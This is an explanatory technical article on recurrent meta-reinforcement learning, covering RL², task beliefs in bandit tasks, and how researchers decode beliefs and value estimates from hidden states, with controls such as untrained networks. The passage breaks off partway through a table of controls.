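# Reading task beliefs and value estimates from the hidden states of recurrent meta-learners

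## How a recurrent network learns a new task with its weights fixed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to increase its total reward. When the agent is a neural network, it normally learns by changing its weights, which set how strongly one unit drives another. Learning this way is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the best Atari-playing networks of the day needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one game, equivalent to nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while the human player in the same comparison needed two hours.

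A recurrent meta-learner learns on two timescales. Researchers first train a recurrent network, whose activations at each moment feed into its activations at the next, on many related tasks. They then freeze the weights and give the network a new task from the same family. Its choices still improve as the task goes on. Because the weights are fixed, the improvement must come from the activations, which carry forward some record of the network's past actions and rewards. Later researchers found quantities in that record that look like beliefs about the task and estimates of future reward.

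Two groups published the method in November 2016. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called it RL² because one reinforcement learning algorithm produces another. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), at DeepMind, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both groups built on older work in supervised learning. Hochreiter and colleagues had shown in 2001 that a recurrent network could learn a new function with its weights fixed if it received, at each step, the correct answer to the previous step. RL² replaces the correct answer with the last action and the last reward. It remains a standard reference point, and *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the baseline.

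### The agent

At each time step $t$ the network receives an observation $o_t$, the action $a_{t-1}$ that it took one step earlier, and the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed. It combines these with its previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the vector of activations carried over from the last step, and computes a new hidden state and two outputs:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad \hat V_t = V_\theta(h_t)$$

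Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability for each available action, and the agent samples its next action from these probabilities. The critic output $\hat V_t$ is a single number that predicts the reward still to come.

For $f_\theta$, Wang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An ordinary recurrent network has to learn a precise mapping merely to keep a piece of information unchanged from one step to the next. An LSTM holds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which copies itself forward by default:

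$$c_t = g^{\text{forget}}_t \circ c_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}_t \circ \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = g^{\text{out}}_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The gates $g$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, recomputed at every step, and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. The gates control how much old content is erased, how much of the new candidate content $\tilde c_t$ is added, and how much of the result is passed to the rest of the network. The networks are small. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the same arrangement as a theory of the prefrontal cortex, used 48 LSTM units for most of its simulations.

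The two groups differed in how much of the network the policy and critic share, which matters when looking for value estimates inside it. In most simulations with the 2018 DeepMind agent, the policy and critic share every layer except the last, so training pushes the shared hidden state to carry whatever the critic needs. Duan and colleagues used a different recurrent unit, the GRU, and gave the critic a separate network in most experiments, so nothing in that set-up directly trains the policy's hidden state to predict reward.

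Many tasks consist of several episodes, each a fresh attempt from a starting position. RL² keeps the hidden state when an episode ends and resets it only when a new task begins. (Duan and colleagues call the series of episodes on one task a "trial", while Wang and colleagues call the whole task an "episode" and a single choice a "trial".) Duan and colleagues showed the effect in small mazes that the agent saw through simulated vision. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Its memory was imperfect, and it occasionally searched again for a target it had already found.

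### What training changes and what stays fixed at test

The outer loop is the training process that adjusts $\theta$. Its goal is the outer return, which Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid M,\theta)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t \right]$$

$M$ is a task drawn from the distribution $p(M)$, and $\tau$ is everything that happens while the agent works on it, over $H$ episodes of $T$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum covers the whole task, including the early steps when the agent still performs poorly. Training therefore favours an exploratory action only if the information gained later brings in more reward than the agent gives up by exploring.

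Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic to raise $J$. The outer loop compares the return that followed an action with the critic's prediction. If the return was higher, it adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in that situation, and if lower, less likely. It also moves the critic's prediction towards the return, and a further term keeps the policy from becoming too certain too early. Backpropagation through time carries these corrections back through earlier steps, up to 100 in the main bandit experiments. The return from a choice at step 40 can therefore change how the network learns to store a reward from step 3.

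The inner loop is the change in hidden state and behaviour within one task.

| Quantity | During training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The outer loop updates them | Frozen |
| Hidden state | Changes at every step, resets between tasks | The same |
| Reward | Enters as an input and also drives the weight updates | Enters as an input only |
| Critic output | Serves as the baseline for weight updates | Drives no update |

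Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat the critic's output layer as something to discard after training. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues (2016) removed the reward input and left the other inputs in place, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance.

### A two-armed bandit

The simplest test bed is the two-armed Bernoulli bandit. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is $p_1$ for the left arm and $p_2$ for the right. Both probabilities are hidden from the agent. Wang and colleagues (2016) draw $p_1$ and $p_2$ independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each new task and hold them constant for 100 pulls. The network receives only its last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull.

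In this example with invented outcomes, the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.25 and the right arm with probability 0.75. The hidden state starts from the same value in every task, so the first pull cannot depend on these probabilities. The agent pulls left and gets no reward. The input "left, 0" changes the hidden state, and the policy now favors the right arm. The right arm gives a reward on the next two pulls and then fails. The network's input is now "right, 0" plus the pull number, exactly what it would have received if all four pulls had been failures on the right. The hidden state differs, though, because it also reflects the two successes on the right and the failure on the left. After one more failure on the left, the agent chooses the right arm for nearly all the remaining pulls, with the same weights it had at the start.

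Wang and colleagues (2018) plotted real runs with these payoffs and with a closer pair, 0.6 and 0.4. In both cases the network moved from trying each arm to settling on the better one, but it took longer with the closer pair. Alver and Precup used a simpler problem with two possible tasks, in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. Their agent chose its first arm at random and then pulled the rewarding arm for the rest of its ten pulls, for an average total reward of 9.5. No agent could do better, since the first pull has to be a guess.

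After training on 20,000 bandits, the agent of Wang and colleagues (2016) lost less reward on new ones than two standard hand-designed rules, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which computes the best possible play. The agent's results average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they show what the method can achieve more than how a typical run performs. Duan and colleagues had similar results with more arms. With five arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for their approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected less than the approximation, 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player directly, and it matched that player's score. So the network could hold what it needed in its hidden state, and the weak point was the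 outer loop's search for the weights.

What the network learns also depends on its training tasks. Wang and colleagues (2016) trained some agents on bandits with linked arms, where $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so a failure on one arm is evidence that the other is more likely to give a reward. These agents did better on linked bandits than agents trained on independent arms, but worse on independent bandits.

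### Why the best policy needs memory

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state contains everything relevant to the next choice, as in a board game with all the pieces in view. When an agent does not know its task, the full state of its world is the pair $(M, s_t)$, where $M$ is the task and $s_t$ is the visible situation within it. The agent sees only $s_t$ and its own last action and reward, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Duan and colleagues trace this reduction to Feldbaum's 1960 work on dual control theory, in which he already recognised that dynamic programming can solve such problems in principle but seldom in practice.

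The bandit task requires memory because the better next pull can depend on earlier outcomes as well as the latest one. Suppose the left arm has been pulled ten times and the right arm never, and the last pull failed. The better next pull may well be left if the first nine pulls were all rewarded, but right if none were. A policy that depends only on the latest input must treat these two histories alike, so it loses reward in at least one of them.

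In this bandit, the policy only needs to remember four counts, the successes and failures on each arm, because the order of events doesn't matter. Ten pulls can unfold in $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different ways, but they produce only 286 different sets of counts. A summary is a sufficient statistic if it keeps everything needed to choose the best action, and it is minimal if it keeps nothing else. Beck and colleagues note that for meta-learning in general, the task belief (the posterior distribution over tasks) together with the visible state is one such statistic. Bayes' rule updates the belief after every observation.

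Memory also makes it worthwhile to seek information. Wang and colleagues (2016) built an 11-armed bandit in which one hidden arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, but its exact payout identified the arm that paid 5. On the first pull, the informative arm was worth 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. The trained agent still pulled the informative arm first, then collected 5 on every remaining pull. However, Kuo and colleagues found that RL² learned to pull the informative arm but did not consistently use the information when the reward input lacked the convenient encoding that Wang and colleagues had supplied.

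### Value, prediction error and decoder

The value of a situation is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Because the situation here includes everything the agent remembers, value is a function of the hidden state:

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; h_t \right]$$

A reward prediction error measures how far events departed from that expectation. It is the reward received, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value predicted before:

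$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

No reward follows the last pull of a bandit, so the middle term is zero. If the agent pulls an arm that it correctly values at 0.75, a win gives an error of +0.25 and a loss gives −0.75. Over many such pulls, the errors average to zero. During training, the outer loop uses errors of this kind, usually computed over several steps, to change the weights. The outer loop no longer runs at test, so if a signal in the activations followed the same pattern, it would have to serve some other function or none.

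A decoder, or probe, is a separate model that researchers fit afterwards to predict some quantity $y_t$ from the hidden state. The simplest is a linear regression:

$$\hat y_t = W h_t + b$$

Researchers choose $W$ and $b$ to make $\hat y_t$ as close as possible to $y_t$ on one set of runs, then measure the fit on held-out runs. Wang and colleagues (2018) did this with a bandit task whose payoffs were stable in some periods and reversed repeatedly in others. They computed an ideal Bayesian observer's estimate of the payoffs' volatility at each moment and fitted a regression to predict it from the network's activations. A good fit shows that the activations contain this information, but Kuo and colleagues warn that the evidence is only correlational and doesn't show whether the network uses it.

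### Two readings of the same network

Wang and colleagues (2016) describe the trained network as implementing "a second, quite separate RL procedure", which explores and improves its own policy from reward. If so, a value estimate in the hidden state could belong to a learner with an inner objective, a criterion inside the network for ranking its own actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a trained model that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and notes that its objective may differ from the one used in training. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe the network more simply: the hard inference happens during training, and afterward the network's memory only steps through summaries of the data. The network would then have an amortized policy, a mapping from history to action worked out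 in advance to increase the outer return.

In a bandit task, an agent that looks up its moves is hard to tell apart from one that computes values. A ten-pull game with two arms has 715 possible situations in which the agent must choose, each defined by the successes and failures on each arm so far. Someone could work out the best choice for each situation in advance and store the answers in a table. An agent that kept the four counts and looked up its next move would explore, settle on the better arm and earn the maximum expected reward, without comparing any values as it played. Yet the counts determine both the task belief and the value of the situation, so a flexible enough decoder could recover both from the agent's memory. A program that estimated the value of each arm afresh before every pull could make the same choices, and the same decoder would succeed on it too, so distinguishing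 the two requires other evidence.

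## Task beliefs in the hidden state

A record of wins and losses does not tell an agent which bandit it is playing, but it makes some bandits more probable than others. The task belief expresses this exactly. It is the posterior probability of each task $M$ given the history $\tau_t$, which is everything the agent has observed, done and received up to time $t$:

$$b_t(M) = p(M \mid \tau_t)$$

Before the first action, the belief equals the prior $p(M)$, the distribution that supplies the training tasks. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each task by the probability of the latest events under that task, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

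$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{b_t(M)\; P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M)}{\sum_{M'} b_t(M')\; P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M')}$$

Suppose there are only two possible bandits. In the first, the left arm pays with probability 0.75 and the right with 0.25, and in the second these are swapped. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. A win on the left is three times as likely in the first bandit, so the belief in it rises to 0.75. A second win on the left raises it to 0.9, and a loss there then brings it back to 0.75.

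*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) shows that the agent's policy cancels out of the belief update. The policy depends on the history and not on the hidden task, so the chosen action had the same probability under every task. Humplik and colleagues used this to train an explicit belief module on data from older policies. For the same reason, if the task distribution is simple enough, researchers studying an ordinary recurrent meta-learner can compute the correct belief for any recorded run, however badly the agent played, and compare it with the hidden state.

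### The belief in a two-armed bandit

Take one arm of the bandit with independent, uniformly drawn payoffs, and call its payoff probability $p$. The probability of a particular sequence of $s$ successes and $f$ failures is $p^s(1-p)^f$. The prior is flat, so the posterior has the same shape, and rescaling it gives the Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$:

$$b_t(p) = \frac{(s+f+1)!}{s!\,f!}\; p^s (1-p)^f, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p \mid s, f] = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

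Pulling one arm gives no information about the other, so the belief about the pair is the product of two Beta distributions, and the four counts determine it completely.

In the run described earlier, the agent failed once on the left, then succeeded twice and failed once on the right. Its belief about the left arm should be Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, and its belief about the right arm should be Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 3/5. The second failure on the left lowers that arm's mean to 1/4.

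The belief also records how uncertain each estimate is. An arm with one success and one failure and an arm with ten of each both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the first and 0.10 for the second. When many pulls remain, the less familiar arm is the better one to try because it is more likely to be very good.

Different task families need different statistics. With linked arms, a failure on the left counts the same as a success on the right, so two counts are enough. Kuo and colleagues also used bandits in which each arm switches between a good and a bad state, with a 10 percent chance of switching at every step. The order of events matters in these bandits because older outcomes are weaker evidence of an arm's current state. The belief consists of two probabilities, one for each arm being in its good state. If $b$ is one of these probabilities after the latest outcome,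 it becomes $0.9b + 0.1(1-b)$ before the next pull to account for a possible switch.

### What it means for a hidden state to represent a belief

Researchers often say that a network represents or encodes the belief. This could mean that the hidden state contains the belief, is equivalent to it, or keeps only the part that matters for action.

A hidden state contains the belief if some function $g$ recovers it after every history, so that $g(h_t) = b_t$. This is a weak condition, since even a network that stored a complete list of its pulls and outcomes would meet it, because $g$ could compute the counts from the list. A linear decoder is a stricter test because it succeeds only if a weighted sum of activations gives the belief.

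The hidden state is equivalent to the belief only if the belief also determines the hidden state and the two stay matched as new observations arrive. Any two histories with the same counts must then lead to the same hidden state. The list-keeping network doesn't meet this requirement, because it stores a success followed by a failure differently from a failure followed by a success. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested for equivalence by mapping the states of trained and ideal agents onto each other. Kuo and colleagues found that RL² can earn nearly the best possible return without this equivalence.

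A network that keeps only the information it needs to choose actions may store less than the full belief. On the last pull of a bandit, an untried arm and an arm with four successes and four failures both have an expected reward of 0.5, so a network that no longer distinguished them would lose no reward. With fifty pulls left, it would lose some reward, because the untried arm is more worth exploring.

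*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) ranks such summaries of history by what they can predict. A summary that predicts the next reward and the next observation, as a belief does, always contains enough to predict the best achievable return from each action. A summary that predicts these returns may not predict the next observation, since two histories can have the same returns but lead to different observations. The paper places recurrent agents trained without a model of their environment in this weaker category, so their memory may not hold the full belief even when they have learned the optimal values.

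### Why training should produce something like a belief

Ortega and colleagues give the main theoretical reason to expect beliefs in these networks. Their argument starts with a program that draws a task at random, generates a sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from it, and trains a network to predict each observation from the earlier ones. The network never receives the task's identity. Its training loss, averaged over many draws, approximates the expected loss over the task distribution.

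Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same history. Tasks that tend to produce this history are over-represented among them, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The next observation therefore follows the posterior predictive distribution:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})\; P(M \mid x_{<t})$$

If a million arms have payoff probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each is pulled once, about half a million pay out. Good arms are over-represented in this group, and about two thirds of the group pay out when pulled again. The Beta mean formula gives the same answer, $(1+1)/(2+1)$. A network trained to predict the second outcome after a first success has the lowest loss if it answers 2/3, so training pushes it towards the Bayesian answer without anyone computing a posterior.

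The network receives only the latest observation and its own memory, so it can predict correctly after every history only if its memory carries a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with coins of unknown bias, for which the counts of heads and tails are sufficient. They trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the theoretical one, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. The resemblance is visual, comes from one small network, and was not backed by a measure of how closely the points coincide.

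The same argument applies to reward. Among training runs that share a history, tasks occur in the proportions given by the belief, so the policy with the highest average return across those runs is the one that is best under the belief. This return includes both immediate reward and later reward gained by using information the policy has gathered. This Bayes-optimal policy maximises the outer return. A network can follow it only if its hidden state distinguishes every pair of histories that require different behaviour.

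An agent trained on reward can drop any information that never changes its best action, but a predictor has to keep whatever bears on the next observation. Full beliefs may therefore be easier to find in predictors. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that a linear map recovers the smallest sufficient set of beliefs from the activations of simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs trained to predict the next symbol.

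The conclusion also depends on training having found the best solution, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The network must be able to express that solution, and the optimiser must reach it. Training can miss it even on bandits, where RL² fell short of the Gittins approximation with 50 arms. For histories that never occurred in training, including longer ones, the conclusion depends on how well the network generalises. The objective also doesn't force the memory to be minimal. Two training runs with different random starting weights can produce different sets of memory states, both with redundant distinctions.

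### Replacing memory with the answer

Alver and Precup tested the belief account by comparing the behaviour of RL² with that of an agent they call RL¹, which has the same kind of recurrent network but loses its memory at the end of each episode. From the second episode on, RL¹ receives the identity of the current task as part of its observation. If the only useful information RL² carries between episodes is a belief about the task, the two agents should perform alike.

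RL¹ performed as well as RL² in two environments. In the ten-pull bandit where only one arm gives a reward, each pull counts as an episode, and RL¹ matched RL²'s average of 9.5. In the second environment, the agent starts in a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end and has two episodes to reach it. Both agents searched in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second, averaging 15.5 steps. The learning curves were also similar over 20 training runs.

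Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief about the task, but the match supports only the narrower claim that knowing the task is an adequate substitute for whatever RL² remembers between episodes. They did not decode anything from the hidden state. Each environment has only two tasks, and in the bandit one pull reveals which task the agent faces, so the correct belief has three possible values: undecided, certain of one task, or certain of the other. An agent that remembered only "left was rewarded" or "repeat the last successful move" would behave identically. The agent never has to weigh mixed evidence, which it would have to do in a bandit with uncertain rewards.

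Their account helps explain some failures that other researchers reported. In one, an RL² agent that had learned to run a simulated ant robot forwards could not adapt when the task was to run backwards. Bayes' rule would predict this if the agent's prior covered only the training tasks, because a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In another, RL² did poorly when rewards were rare, which leaves an agent that learns about its task from rewards with little evidence to update on. But both failures could have other causes, such as too little variety in training or the general difficulty of learning from rare rewards.

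### Measuring how much of the belief is present

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, looked at hidden states directly. They measured the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the correct belief $b$:

$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \log_2 \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\,p(b)} \right]$$

The mutual information between the hidden state and the belief is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the belief. It is zero if the two are independent and positive if they depend on each other in any way, linear or not. The estimate was a lower bound, found by training another neural network.

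Each of their agents learned a single partially observable environment, so they were not recurrent meta-learners. They used Q-learning, in which a network predicts the return from each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The relevant belief is about the environment's current state, which can change as the agent moves, but some of the hidden variables stay fixed for a whole episode, much as a task does.

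In one environment, a T-shaped maze, a signal at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent must remember it along a 50-step corridor. The maze has 102 non-final states (51 positions in each of two layouts), so a perfect belief carries $\log_2 102$, or 6.67, bits. During training, the mutual information rose to about 6.5 bits in the best networks, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits and layout for only one. But a network with 6.5 bits is missing only 0.17 bits in total, so it must have remembered at least about 0.83 bits about the layout.

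In a second environment, the agent climbs a mountain and senses only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing at the start. Returns rose sharply as mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. The correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in the 50-step maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other maze and mountain environments. Both quantities grow with training, which would produce some correlation even if neither caused the other.

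The team then added variables unrelated to reward. Each one drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. As training went on, the hidden state came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. This is the most direct evidence here that training favours the part of the belief that matters for action. Even so, with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about four randomly drifting variables.

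Lambrechts and colleagues point out that predicting the return from every action generally requires remembering more than choosing the best one does. An RL² agent trained by policy gradients might therefore keep less information in its hidden state. They expected similar results for such agents but did not test them.

Agents trained in the RL² manner do show a different kind of surplus in their hidden states. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mazes and simple video games. Once an agent had worked out its task, its hidden state settled into a loop that repeated with each episode. A belief about a fixed maze would hardly change by then, so the moving part of the hidden state must reflect something else, such as how far the agent has got in the current episode. After small disturbances to the hidden state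 or the agent's position, the trained networks' activity soon returned to the loop, whereas in networks with random weights the same disturbances grew.

### Reading a belief with linear decoders

Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, decoded beliefs from a recurrent meta-learner that has to weigh noisy evidence. Their agent chooses between two or three snacks of unknown value. At each step it can either pick a snack or attend to one and receive a noisy sample of its value. Attending carries a small penalty, which is larger when the agent switches to another snack. The network is a GRU with 48 units, trained on 12 million such choices, each a new task with new values.

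The correct belief about each snack is a normal distribution, described by its mean $\mu$ and its precision $\lambda$, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a standard deviation of 4.33 and the noise in each sample has a standard deviation of 7. A new sample $x$ changes the belief about the attended snack as follows:

$$\lambda' = \lambda + \frac{1}{7^2}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + \frac{1/7^2}{\lambda'}\,(x - \mu)$$

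The first sample moves the mean about 28 percent of the way from its old value to the sample. The tenth moves it only about 8 percent of the way, because the belief has become more precise.

Chen and colleagues computed these means and precisions for each run, then fitted linear decoders to predict them and the identity of the attended snack from the hidden state. They scored the decoders with five-fold cross-validation and averaged the results over five networks trained from different random seeds. They describe the accuracy as near-perfect for every variable, with both two and three snacks, and their plot shows the scores well apart from a shuffled-label baseline.

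Decoding the posterior mean is the most informative result, because the network has to combine samples from different times with the right weights to compute it. The attended snack is part of the network's current input, so decoding it requires no memory. The precision depends only on how many samples the agent has taken of a snack, so the network only needs to count them. The shuffled baseline shows that the decoders did not succeed by chance, but it does not show that training created the information. Kuo and colleagues found that a flexible decoder can also recover beliefs from untrained recurrent layers.

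The geometry of the hidden states gives some evidence about the update. With two snacks, Chen and colleagues found one main direction of variation for each posterior mean and a third for the attended snack. Sampling a snack moved the hidden state along that snack's direction, and the steps became shorter as samples accumulated, as they should under the equation for $\mu'$. Sampling left and then right took the network to roughly the same place as sampling right and then left. They describe this as "a certain degree of invariance", but equivalence with the belief would require complete invariance. They plotted the hidden states with the noise in the samples switched off, so the plots show how the network responds to clean evidence rather than how accurately it averages noisy evidence.

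The direction that encodes a value can change during a task. In a related task, the agent sampled one option twice and then the other twice. When evidence about the second option arrived, the direction that encoded the first option's value rotated, and the second option's value was encoded close to the first's original direction. Chen and colleagues found the same rotation in recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques making similar choices. A decoder fitted early in the task could therefore output the wrong option's value later on, even though the hidden state contained both values throughout.

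In a harder planning task, the agent did not behave as if it kept an exact record. It had to find a rewarding path through a tree of 11 locations and was penalised each time it looked up the reward at one of them. It often looked up the same nearby locations again, which would be pointless with a perfect memory of the tree. Finding a good reward made it favour the path leading there, but when both branches beyond a location turned out badly, its preference for that location did not fall as an exact calculation would require. This error had surprisingly little effect on the agent's behaviour, so training on the outer return created little pressure to correct it.

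## Why untrained networks also pass decoding tests

A decoder's score depends on the decoder as well as on the hidden state. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) describes decoders as measuring recoverability, which is whether an observer adapted to a representation can extract a given property from it. A high score on held-out runs shows that the hidden state contains the information and that this class of decoder can extract it. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the state may hold it in a form the decoder cannot read.

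Neither result shows that training put the information in the hidden state. The task belief is a function of past actions and rewards, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that an expressive enough decoder can recover any property computable from the input. The same is true of decoding from a recurrent network's hidden state as long as that state preserves the history, which it often does even with random weights.

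### A random network that keeps a record

Suppose an agent pulls one arm three times. Its network has a single unit, and its random starting weights happen to give this update:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 after a win (W) and 0 after a loss (L). The eight possible histories lead to eight different hidden states:

| Wins | Final hidden state for each history | Correct posterior mean |
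|---|---|---|
| 0 | LLL: 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | WLL: 0.25, LWL: 0.5, LLW: 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | WWL: 0.75, WLW: 1.25, LWW: 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | WWW: 1.75 | 0.8 |

A flexible decoder can recover the number of wins perfectly by learning which count goes with each of the eight values. A linear decoder cannot recover it exactly from this one unit, because 0.75 stands for two wins and the larger value 1 stands for only one, but the best straight line through the eight histories still explains 78 percent of the variance in both the number of wins and the posterior mean. With three units of this kind that forget at different rates, some weighted sum of their activations equals the number of wins exactly. This is possible even though the network has learned nothing about bandits, because its activations hold a fading record of its inputs, from which the decoder computes the number of wins.

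Mikulik and colleagues call this a reservoir effect. They suggest that each input history very probably produces its own path through the memory space of a large untrained recurrent network, which would explain why they could map the states of untrained bandit agents closely onto ideal ones. Engineers use the same property in reservoir computing, where they train only a linear readout on top of a fixed random recurrent network.

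### Trained and random networks on the same task

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, compared trained and untrained networks on tasks from experiments with mice. The mouse smells an odor and receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The next odor follows after a pause of random length. One version of the task always delivers the reward, and the other omits it without any signal on 10 percent of trials. The mouse's actions don't affect the reward, so the only problem is to predict how much reward is still to come.

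The simulation divides time into steps of 200 milliseconds and has 25 situations, each defined by whether a reward is pending and how much time has passed. The correct belief is a probability for each situation. In the version with omissions, an odor means that a reward is on its way with probability 0.9. This probability falls as time passes without a reward. By the time half of the rewards would have arrived, it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and after the last possible reward time, at step 14, it drops to zero.

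Hennig and colleagues trained GRU networks with 50 units to predict discounted future reward from the odor and reward signals. The training objective did not include beliefs. They trained 12 networks on each version, and after training, the networks' prediction errors nearly matched those of a model that computes exact beliefs. The researchers then checked the activations for three signs of a belief.

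The first analysis used a linear decoder to estimate the belief's 25 probabilities. On held-out trials, the decoder explained 61 percent of their variance when every trial had a reward, and 67 percent in the version with omissions. Before training, the same networks scored 38 and 41 percent. Training therefore added a good deal of linearly readable information, even though the training target was a single number and the belief has 25. But the networks had already reached about three fifths of each trained score with random weights.

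Another linear decoder predicted the true situation at each step. On average, no observer with the same evidence can predict it better than the exact belief does. The decoder came close to this limit with trained networks and did clearly worse with untrained ones.

The remaining test concerned how the activity changes over time. During a long silence, the belief stops changing once the agent becomes certain that it is in the pause between trials. After a reward, this takes 10 steps, the minimum length of a pause. After an odor in the version with omissions, it takes until the last possible reward time has passed. Hennig and colleagues gave each network a single odor or a single reward, followed by silence, and counted the steps until its activity returned to its resting point. Every trained network took longer after an odor than after a reward, as the belief does, but the untrained networks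 did not show this pattern. Networks trained with omissions had to learn when a reward could no longer come, and all of them settled sooner after an odor than any network trained without omissions.

### Network size and the choice of random weights

Hennig and colleagues repeated the tests on networks with 2 to 100 units. Two units were enough to predict value accurately, but decoders recovered the beliefs and the task's true state less well from small trained networks than from large ones. An agent can therefore predict reward well in this task without a full belief. Decoding scores also rose with size in untrained networks, because a linear decoder can combine fading traces of past inputs from more units. Comparing a large trained network with a small untrained one would therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

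They also built random networks to work as reservoirs. They multiplied a random recurrent weight matrix by a gain, which controls how long the response to an input lasts, and trained only the linear value readout. Over a range of gains, these networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and linear decoders could recover the beliefs and the true situation from them. However, their settling times did not match the belief's. At a gain of 1.9, one of the best settings, activity took around 200 steps to settle after an odor, while the belief took 15. On average, activity took just as long to settle after a reward as after an odor.

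Settling time separated trained from untrained networks at every size, which makes it the best of the three tests for detecting training. It is weaker evidence that a network tracks beliefs. The two-unit networks passed even though decoders recovered beliefs poorly from them, and a network that tracked only value could also pass, because value in this task is a weighted sum of the belief probabilities and settles when they do.

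### What carries over to meta-learners

Each of these networks learned a single task, so none is a recurrent meta-learner. In the closest experiment, the reward stayed small or large for blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer the current block from the rewards. Trained networks kept a different resting activity for each type of block, over the range of pauses used in training. But a single reward reveals the block, so the network never had to weigh mixed evidence, which a bandit agent must do.

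The reservoir effect carries over because it depends on the architecture and the decoder, not on the training tasks. It would explain why Kuo and colleagues could recover beliefs from untrained bandit agents. The percentages depend on the task, the network size and the starting weights, so they do not carry over.

Unlike in the mouse tasks, a meta-learner's actions determine what evidence it receives, so a trained agent and an untrained one would see different histories. For a fair comparison, researchers need to feed both networks the same recorded actions and rewards. They also need a different test of dynamics, because a bandit with fixed payoffs has no settling time to measure. They could check whether the order of outcomes affects the hidden state. The belief is the same after WLL and LLW, but the random unit above ends at 0.25 after WLL and at 1 after LLW.

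### Controls for a decoding claim

Five controls address different reasons why a decoder might succeed.

| Control | How to apply it to a bandit agent | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Feed the same histories to the same architecture with random weights | The architecture alone makes the belief decodable |
| Raw history | Give the decoder the list of pulls and outcomes in place of the hidden state | The belief is just as easy to read from the inputs |
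| Shuffled or arbitrary targets | Replace the correct beliefs with shuffled values or random labels | The decoder succeeds by chance or by memorising |
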